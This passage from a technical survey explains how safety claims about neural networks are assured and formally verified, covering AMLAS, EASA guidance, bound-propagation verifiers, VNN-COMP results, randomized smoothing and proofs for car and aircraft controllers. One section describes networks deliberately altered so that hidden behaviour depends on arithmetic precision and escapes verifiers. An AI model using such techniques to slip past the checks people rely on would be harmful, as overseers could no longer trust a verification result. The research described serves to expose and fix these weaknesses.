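The most developed reply accepts that the weights carry no record of intent and puts the record in the training data and the training process instead. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out a six-stage method called AMLAS, which treats data as a way of encoding a specification. (They have conventional learned components in mind, such as image classifiers, and not language models.) Their worked example is a car that has to obey stop signs:

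| Level | What the developers write down |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car obeys stop signs |
| Sign detector | It detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres; it reports a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames; it places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Trained model | It has a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and with damaged or partly hidden signs |
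| Data | The examples are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |

At each level the developers have to argue that the new requirements fairly translate the ones above. After training, they check the model on data kept out of training, and then again inside the car. The output is an assurance case, a structured argument that links the safety claim to this evidence.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, takes a similar approach, called learning assurance, in its March 2024 guidance. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and performs well enough on new data. Software development is usually drawn as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification going up the other. EASA and the company Daedalean extended the V into a W. *Concepts of Design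 Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes it step by step. The W adds steps for collecting the data, training the model, checking the trained model, and checking it again after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer.

Writing all this down gives a reviewer, who cannot object to a weight, something to criticize, such as a data set with no photographs of signs in fog or a badly translated requirement. The stop-sign example shows how easily a requirement can be mistranslated. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more of the signs without raising false alarms. A detector that found 90% of the stop signs with no false alarms, and could not find the rest at any setting, would score 0.90. It would satisfy the requirement on the model while missing one sign in ten, although the requirement on the detector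 allows it to miss only one frame in twenty. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to catch this, because developers have to show separately that the chosen score satisfies the requirements above it.

But good data does not determine what a network learns from it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a developer who recognises racial bias as a hazard and removes race from the training data. The data then matches the developer's intent, but the network can still find a stand-in for race, such as zip code, and reproduce the bias. The data also may not fully reflect the written intent, because training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system label them, and nobody designed that system's weights either.

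Good results on the training examples don't close the gap, since training works by producing those results. Salay and colleagues make this point when they call a trained model "correct by construction" with respect to its training set and deny that training is a form of verification. Checks on held-out data do test the model, but like other tests, they are limited in the failure rates they can support.

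Innocuity is the hardest property to establish with this approach. Paul and colleagues concede that engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements, so they propose analyzing failures instead. Engineers list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then write a requirement to deal with each, either on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. If they have dealt with every possible failure, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable outcome, whatever that part is for.

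That inference is valid, but its conclusion depends on the list of failure conditions being complete. Paul and colleagues note how hard it is to prove mathematically that engineers have found all the failure conditions of a system in a real environment. They also expect the network to give wrong outputs for some ordinary images that training did not prepare it for. To catch these errors, they rely on the flight management system, which announces a failure when the corrections derived from three cameras disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check would catch a dirty lens on one camera. But if all three channels run the same network, an odd runway marking could produce matching errors in all three, which would raise no alarm.

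Regulators have so far accepted this kind of evidence only for less critical functions. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. In its 2024 guidance, EASA rules out networks at levels A and B for now because experience is limited and developers do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives. The joint standard that SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting also excludes levels A and B. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Paul and colleagues applied the Overarching Properties to a level A system, but this was a research exercise and does not represent FAA policy.

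The guidance is also still changing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), gave the public three months to comment. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about how a system will operate into evidence about the network, and in tracing one to the other. The same link between assumptions and evidence breaks in the runway example, though here the weakness is in the guidance itself.

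### Requiring a property of the whole function

Another reply is that a single weight is the wrong place to look for a purpose. The unit described earlier, with weights 3 and −1, passes on 1 when it receives 2 and 5. If the next layer multiplies that by 4, the unit contributes 4. Doubling the unit's weights to 6 and −2 and halving the next weight to 2 leaves the contribution at 4, because the unit now passes on 2. The two versions agree for every other input as well, so the network behaves the same even though all three weights have changed. The value of one weight therefore means little on its own, and it is not surprising that nobody can say what requirement it serves.

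Paul and colleagues define correctness by comparing the implementation with its intended behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions. This definition does not mention parts, so it can apply to the behaviour of the whole network. Engineers usually gain confidence in correctness by tracing requirements to lines of code, because they can read code. If they could establish the behaviour of the whole function in some other way, such as a mathematical proof about the finished weights, they would not need to trace anything. The objection's third step, that engineers must trace requirements to parts, is therefore customary in software engineering but not logically necessary.

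The FAA seems to lean this way. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agency's concern that the draft standard emphasizes the development process over evaluating the network that flies. The FAA has instead described characteristics of a finished model, none of which depends on what an individual weight is for, and expects applicants to write requirements on them. They include the expected error, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data covers the range of valid inputs.

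Collins Aerospace has taken one small network through this process. The network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The FAA agreed on what evidence it would accept for an advisory function at level D, with the pilot always in charge. This is about as favourable a case as one could find, because the developers can compare the network with the older algorithm, which gives them something close to a complete specification, and the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion.

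Considering the whole function can also establish innocuity, at least when the output is simple. The runway network outputs an angle, and whatever happens inside it can affect the aircraft only through that number. If engineers knew the angle was accurate to within half a degree for every image the cameras could produce, they would not have to worry about leftover parts, because those parts could cause harm only by making the angle wrong. They would still have to check that the computer delivers the angle on time. A chatbot's output is text, which can be harmful in more ways than anyone can list, so proving one property of it would not rule out every harm.

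This reply supplies the missing link between specification and weights, but only where a specification exists. Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications for the pedestrian detector. For example, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, the developers can build that rule into training or check for violations afterwards. This would stop the car from mistaking a lamp post for a person, but not from mistaking a postbox for one or, more dangerously, missing a real pedestrian.

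### Metals

The design intent in a nuclear weapon's weak link lies in the decision to put a particular material in a particular place. Engineers did not design the material's atoms or its melting point. A developer who trains a network, studies how it behaves and then decides to use it has made the same kind of decision. An object can therefore support a first-principles claim even though nobody intended its internal structure.

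The comparison weakens the objection, but developers still need a law that predicts how the network will behave. The engineer who chose the weak link knew how its material would behave in fires that nobody had staged, whereas the developer who chose the network knows only how it behaved on the inputs somebody tried. The objection therefore holds without any reference to purpose. Even developers who choose a network deliberately have only its test results to rely on, unless they have a specification to check it against and a law or proof that covers untried inputs.

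## How a property of a fixed network is proved

Once training has stopped, a network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove things about it. Call the function f. Developers choose a set of inputs D and a condition P on the output, and try to prove that

for every x in D, the output f(x) satisfies P.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the usual form of a safety property for neural networks. A verifier is a program that takes f, D and P and tries to prove or disprove the claim. It may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in D whose output violates P), or run out of time. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property. The proof treats the weights as plain numbers, so it works even though nobody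 knows what any of them is for.

Researchers have for years tested proof methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise a pilot how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, scores five possible pieces of advice, and recommends the one with the lowest score. Katz, Barrett and colleagues defined ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). In one of them, D contains every situation in which the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and P is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score.

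Most tasks don't allow such a direct description of D. Nobody can write down the set of all photographs of stop signs, for example. Developers therefore often prove local robustness instead, which means that the answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance ε of one chosen input c:

if ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, then f gives x the same label as c.

The distance is usually the largest change in any single number. One common test uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and an ε of 1/255, which is one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. A person would not notice the difference. But an image of that size has 3,072 numbers, and if each can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible images. A proof covers all of them, which is far more than testing could ever try.

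### Two small proofs by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and adds up their outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU is the usual name for the function, met earlier, that replaces negative totals with zero. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network from the ranges at the previous step. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The unit h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, which makes h₂ 0, but the method ignores this connection because it bounds each unit separately.

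Splitting the problem into two cases restores it:

1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is not positive, so h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
2. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Within each case, both ReLUs are linear, so the network is a linear formula. Every input falls under one of the cases, so the property holds for all inputs.

Splitting becomes expensive when there are many units, so verifiers first try linear relaxation, which replaces the bent graph of each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 touches the graph of ReLU(z) at both ends and lies above it in between. Using this line for both units gives

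y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

Linear relaxation does better than intervals here because it tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. The inputs cancel, and the method proves the property without splitting anything.

It isn't always enough. Let x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and take y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The largest possible value of y is 2, but intervals only show that y ≤ 4. Each ReLU now receives a number between −2 and 2, so the line above it is (z + 2)/2, and linear relaxation gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which can be as high as 3. To prove y ≤ 2, a verifier has to combine relaxation with splitting:

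| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x₁ + 2 | 3 | Split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | Split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₁ | 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | Proved |

This method is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits one unit into its two cases and repeats the process on each. Two units have four combinations of cases, but the verifier only had to settle three branches, because the relaxed bound settled the first without a second split. In a large network, most of the reduction in work comes from settling branches early.

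### How α,β-CROWN does it

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, which is developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. It uses the same two steps as the example, linear bounds and branch-and-bound, and runs them on graphics processors so that it can work on many branches at once.

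To find an upper bound on an output, the program works backwards from it, replacing each ReLU with a line until only a linear formula in the inputs remains. The line must lie above the ReLU if the unit's output has a positive coefficient in the formula, and below it if the coefficient is negative. For the lower line, any αz with α between 0 and 1 works. The α that gives the tightest final bound depends on the rest of the network, so the program adjusts all the α values in small steps, much as training adjusts weights.

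The β values make use of the splits. In the first example, the ranges of the inputs alone show only that x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1. In the case where x₁ ≥ x₂, the quantity x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so adding a non-negative multiple of it can only raise an upper bound:

x₂ − x₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁) + β(x₁ − x₂).

With β = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so h₂ is zero throughout this case. The program searches for good β values the same way it does for α.

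Every permitted choice of α and β gives a correct bound. A poor choice loosens the bound, so the program may have to split more often or may run out of time, but it cannot prove a false property. The program can therefore choose α and β by trial and error and still produce a proof, assuming that it has no bugs and that rounding errors do not invalidate the bounds.

### Why large networks are hard

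Each ReLU that might receive either a positive or a negative number doubles the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so in the worst case there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, many ReLUs receive numbers of only one sign throughout D, and these add no cases. The wider D is, the more ReLUs can receive both positive and negative numbers.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check. Here the solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. But nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

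A benchmark that Manino designed for the competition shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns logic puzzles of a type known as 3-SAT into networks. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions all hold, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one way to build the network is as follows:

- For this condition, add a unit that computes ReLU(c − a − b). It outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break the condition, and 0 for every other choice.
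- Subtract the outputs of all such units from 1. The result is 1 only if every condition holds.
- For each variable x, compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) and require it to be zero, which rules out values between 0 and 1.

The network can then output 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Computer scientists used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Any lower limit on verification time that relied on the hypothesis is therefore no longer supported. The NP-completeness result still holds because it did not rely on the hypothesis. Whether NP-complete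 problems can be solved by fast methods (the P versus NP question) remains open.

A method that takes less than exponential time can still be very slow. One that took 2^√n steps for n variables would qualify, but it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. Translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle also adds many variables, which could cancel the speedup.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, and particular problems can be much easier. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 of Manino's puzzles in both 2025 and 2026, including some with close to 100 variables. One has to look at verifiers' results to know which networks they can handle.

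### What verifiers have settled

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verification tools, has been held every year since 2020. In 2025 the organisers ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Each benchmark was a set of related properties, with a time limit for each property. The tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. They gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gained nothing if they ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool therefore gains points by guessing only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16.

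*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 94% of the 3,373 properties in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote over two months for researchers at Stony Brook University. The organisers marked none of Vibecheck's answers wrong.

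The overall percentage depends heavily on which properties people choose to submit. The results on individual benchmarks are more informative. This table gives the share that α,β-CROWN settled, by proof or by counterexample:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
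| CIFAR-100, small images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80% |
| TinyImageNet, slightly larger images in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

(Some benchmarks use a new random selection of properties each year, so small changes mean little.)

Verifiers did better on VGG16, the largest network in the table, than on the vision transformers, which have about 2,000 times fewer weights. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 properties, and some of them let only one pixel vary, so in those cases few units can switch between active and inactive.

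Proofs are harder for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, than for other networks of the same size. This is because transformers multiply varying quantities together and contain several kinds of curved function, which straight lines fit less well than they fit a ReLU. The benchmark's designers had made these networks shallower and narrower than usual and replaced one standard component. But they had also removed every property that basic linear bounds could prove, so the 61.5% is a success rate on difficult cases.

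SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier entered in 2026, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It produced 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and several benchmarks leave out the properties that linear bounds can settle.

Verification tools often find that a property is false. On ACAS Xu, the leading tools proved 139 of the 186 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Results were worse on the road-sign benchmark, which has 45 properties, based on three photographs for each combination of three networks and five sizes of brightness change. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of them in 2025 and 36 in 2026, and no tool proved any in either year. The networks were not robust even though two of the three read over 95% of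 German signs correctly in testing. They restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so other sign-reading networks may do better.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one of them labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% keep the correct label under any change of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network labels 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 35.5% keep the correct label. Across all six networks, 5% of the properties were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

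### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark to expose these bugs. Its 2025 version had 50 properties, all false, each with a counterexample that ordinary searches would probably miss. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA, which came fourth, wrongly reported 18.

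A verification tool's errors are hard to spot when the correct answers aren't known. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties in a benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every property with a known counterexample, so a tool that answered "true" every time would also have scored close to 100%. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score, although nobody has shown that any of the 200 answers is wrong.

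One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check each step. People would then have to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition, but the rules don't require it yet. A tool that declares a property false must already supply a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

### How far this is from a language model

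OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights in 96 layers, about 1,300 times as many weights as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Some newer models are larger, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, which has about a trillion weights. The number of weights is only a rough measure of how hard a network is to verify, but counting units leads to a similar conclusion. According to Manino and colleagues, verifiers struggle beyond a few million units, even for local robustness, a property to which they are particularly well suited.

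The safeNLP benchmark deals with text but does not require verifying a language model. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30. A network with about 4,000 weights then sorts the sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. Each property states that the small network gives every point in a box the same label. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties true and the other 662 false. These results are exact, but they cover only the small network, not the language model that determines where each sentence falls relative to the boxes.

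Current verifiers therefore cannot prove a property like the one about nerve agents for a whole chatbot. No general theorem rules out such a proof for a particular large network, but the methods would have to improve by several orders of magnitude, and someone would first have to write down D and P.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks because it replaces part of the proof with sampling. Sampling alone would not be enough, because a violation can easily lie between the samples, even in a box of inputs with 30 dimensions. A tool called SobolBox runs the network on well-spread inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and declares a property true if it finds no violation. On the 2025 version of safeNLP, it declared roughly 800 of the 1,080 properties true. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and found that only 433 were true.

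Randomized smoothing gets around this by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019):

1. Start with any classifier f and an input x.
2. Make many copies of x and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Run f on all the noisy copies and count the labels.
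4. Answer with the most common label. This voting procedure is a new classifier, g.

Suppose that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x with probability p, which is more than one half. Then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guarantee reaches to a distance of 1.16.

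The formula comes from the worst possible f. Moving x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and this does the most damage if all the other labels lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. If the winning label starts with probability p, that boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Until the centre of the cloud reaches it, more than half of the cloud is on the near side, so the winning label keeps its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of labels is worse.

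The theorem holds for any f, of any size or internal structure, because the method only runs f and doesn't compute bounds through its layers. Cohen and colleagues applied the method to a network with about 25 million weights that classifies full-size photographs. They certified correct answers for 49% of test images against every change up to a distance of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an existing image-generating network to clean up the noisy copies before an existing classifier labelled them.

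Distance here means straight-line distance, with each brightness value running from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 0.5, an attacker can move one value halfway across the scale, but an attacker who changes all 150,528 values in a photograph equally can move each by only a third of a brightness step. The certified region is therefore very small for changes that affect the whole picture.

Such a certificate combines a theorem with an estimate. The theorem covers every point within distance R, including those never tested. But nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it from the sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, they can claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample produced a radius that is too large.

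Here that chance is cheap to reduce. Three times as many copies, all with the same label, support the same radius with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. In ordinary testing, three billion clean trials were necessary to support a failure rate of one in a billion. The difference is that p itself doesn't have to be anywhere near that close to 1. The developers also generate the noise themselves, so they know the distribution they are sampling from and can make the samples independent, neither of which they can take for granted when they test a system for real use. (The one in a billion is only the chance that the certificate is wrong. It is not a rate of harm.)

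Some newer verifiers also use sampling in a way that gives a weaker guarantee. NNV, an entrant from Vanderbilt University, has a mode for large networks that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method. This method bounds how often a random input from D will violate the property, but an attacker could still find one that does.

The smoothing guarantee applies to g, not to f, so developers have to deploy the voting procedure and run the network many times for each answer. They also have to choose the noise level σ. More noise can extend the radius, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise, so g gets more of them wrong.

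Adding a small amount of noise to each number makes little sense for text, so researchers use random changes such as deleting or replacing words, and each kind of change has its own theorem. The certificate covers only prompts that differ from the original in a limited number of words, but someone trying to get a dangerous answer out of a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt.

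## From a proved property to a safe system

A theorem that covers only small changes to a prompt can be true and still not protect against an attacker who rewrites the prompt. To turn a theorem about a network into a safety claim, developers have to show that the property they proved rules out the harm, that the deployed program computes the function in the proof, and that the system's surroundings behave as they assumed. Nobody has done all of this for a chatbot, but researchers have come fairly close for some small networks that steer cars and aircraft.

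### What a distance can express

Research on proving properties of neural networks has concentrated on local robustness, which can be specified with only an example input and a distance. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, attribute this focus to the difficulty of specifying the correct output for every possible image or text.

But the property isn't defined in terms of stop signs, so a network that misreads a photograph of one, and misreads every nearby image in the same way, is still locally robust there. Developers can also require the network to label the photograph correctly, but the proof still covers only the small region around it. Two photographs of the same sign, taken a second apart, usually differ by more than one brightness step somewhere, so a proof about one rarely covers the other.

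Increasing the distance doesn't help. Suppose brightness values run from 0 to 1 and the proof allows each to change by up to 0.5. A grey picture with every value at 0.5 is then within that distance of every possible image, so a network that was robust around both a stop sign and a speed limit sign would have to give the grey picture both labels. A black sticker on a white part of a sign changes some values by nearly 1, so no single distance of this kind can allow for stickers and still let the network label the two signs differently.

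Developers want to prove that the network reports a stop sign whenever the picture contains one. As with pedestrians, nobody has a formula for which lists of brightness values show a stop sign. Developers could use a second trained network to identify them, but that would prove only that the two networks agree. This can still be worth knowing if people already trust one of them. CAISAR, the software that Alberti and colleagues describe, lets developers state, for example, that the outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 for every valid input. The format used in the verification competition allows only linear conditions on a single network's inputs and outputs, so CAISAR rewrites properties that compare two networks into a form that existing verifiers accept.

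A property proved for a network can also mean something different for the whole program. Many programs rescale an image before the network receives it, and Alberti and colleagues point out that this rescaling is not part of the network that the verifier analyses. Suppose the program divides every brightness value by 0.25. A proof that covers changes of up to 1/255 in the network's input then covers changes of only a quarter of a brightness level in the photograph. Image files store only whole levels, so the proof covers only the original photograph.

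### Rounding errors

Copying weights exactly is easy, but two computers with the same weights can still produce different outputs. Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so above 2⁵³ it can represent only even numbers, and 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Working from left to right,

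2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

A unit in a network may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the function a network computes in exact real-number arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs a deployed network can produce. They proved that the standard ways of computing bounds do not guarantee practical soundness when the order of operations is unknown or varies. They also altered a network that classifies handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One altered version classified 98% of digits correctly at one precision and 0.1% at another.

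Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of them. One of those two networks never misbehaved in any hardware and software setting the researchers tried, so its failure was only a possibility. The other did misbehave, at a precision different from the verifier's.

Somebody had to build these networks to deceive a verifier, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked at both kinds. The method under test relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. If the winning label leads another by m points, and that lead can shrink by at most L points per unit of distance, the winner keeps its lead everywhere within a distance ε as long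 as

m > L × ε.

If the lead is 3, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change.

Murray searched for false certificates from a program that calculates in exact fractions and that other researchers had formally verified. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the distances people normally use. Murray then changed the weights to magnify the rounding errors, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. With these weights, Murray refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for a digit-reading network and 370 (7.9%) for a network that classifies small colour images. The certifying program had no bug, but it assumed real-number arithmetic, which the deployed networks did not use.

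So rounding matters little for a developer who trained the network and is asking about changes of a realistic size, but much more for someone who downloads weights from a stranger.

One remedy, used by Murray, is to add a term to the inequality, so that the lead must also exceed the largest possible effect of rounding anywhere within the distance ε. This removed few certificates except on the colour images, and each check takes milliseconds. Another is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of some small unit. Additions are then exact, provided no total grows too large, so their order doesn't affect the result. Developers can also keep floating point but fix the precision and the order of operations, and have the verifier follow the same order.

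The most direct remedy is to verify the program's code instead of an idealised network. Manino and colleagues give an example of an extra error this could catch. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use inside their units, always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls slightly when x goes from 15 to about 15.000003. A tool that analyses the code can find this, but the tools are not yet good enough for whole networks. Across 912 test programs, eight software verifiers usually gave no verdict. On average, they gave a correct verdict 11% of the time and a wrong one 3% of the time.

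### When physics supplies the specification

A verifier can prove that an ACAS Xu network never gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score in a given situation, but this does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other. The network's advice affects where the aircraft is a second later, which changes the network's next input. A safety proof therefore has to cover the whole loop of network, pilot and aircraft.

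Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, do this by starting from the physics. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. One of their examples is a car that follows another at constant speed. In a simplified version, the gap is d and the rear car is closing it at speed v. Every T seconds a network chooses an acceleration a, and the brakes can slow the car at a rate of at least B. The proof goes as follows:

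1. Find the states in which braking still prevents a crash. Full braking takes a distance of v²/(2B), so a state is safe if d > v²/(2B).
2. Work out which accelerations keep the car in a safe state. Full braking always does. While the gap is still closing, any other choice is acceptable if d − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B), which means that the car could still brake in time T seconds later.
3. Use a verifier to prove that the network makes an acceptable choice in every safe state.
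4. Conclude that a car starting in a safe state never hits the car ahead. Each choice leads to another safe state, so the argument repeats for a drive of any length.

Suppose the car is closing at 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 m/s² and gets a new decision every tenth of a second. It needs 10 metres to stop. With a gap of 11.2 metres it is allowed to coast, because a tenth of a second later it will have 10.2 metres left and still need 10. It is not allowed to accelerate at 2 m/s², because it would then have 10.19 metres left and need 10.4.

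Step 2 produces the kind of specification that the stop sign lacks. It covers every safe state instead of small regions around examples, and it follows from the laws of motion and the goal of not crashing. The conclusion meets the yardstick for a first-principles claim, but it assumes that the sensors report d and v correctly, that the car ahead holds its speed, and that the brakes deliver B. On ice that cuts braking to 1 m/s², the same car needs 50 metres to stop. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply there because the brakes no longer deliver B.

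Teuber and colleagues applied the method to research networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved which advice avoids a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. From that proof, Teuber and colleagues derived a condition on each network's output in terms of the relative altitude, the aircraft's vertical speed and the time until the two aircraft meet. The conditions contained up to 112 different inequalities, many with squares or products that ordinary verifiers cannot handle. Their tool approximates these terms with linear ones, passes the resulting pieces to an ordinary verifier and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact condition.

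A separate network handles each piece of advice the pilot might already be following. Of the eight networks the researchers analysed, two passed. The other six failed, each with thousands of regions of counterexamples. In one encounter, the network recommended a climb and then reversed to a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two successful proofs assume that the other aircraft is flying level. When the researchers allowed it to climb or descend, even a partial search found failures in both networks.

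A third case study, of an airship steering through wind, shows what this kind of proof adds to testing. The controller performed very well on average, but the attempt to prove it safe showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Certificates for controllers, and their current scale

Another way to reason about a whole loop is a Lyapunov function. It assigns every state a number, much like energy, that falls with every step until the system reaches its target. Take a cart at distance x from its target, and a network with two hidden units that outputs

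u = ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x),

which equals −x/2 for every x. If each step moves the cart by u, the new distance is x/2. The function V = x² then drops to a quarter of its value at every step, so the cart approaches the target from any starting point.

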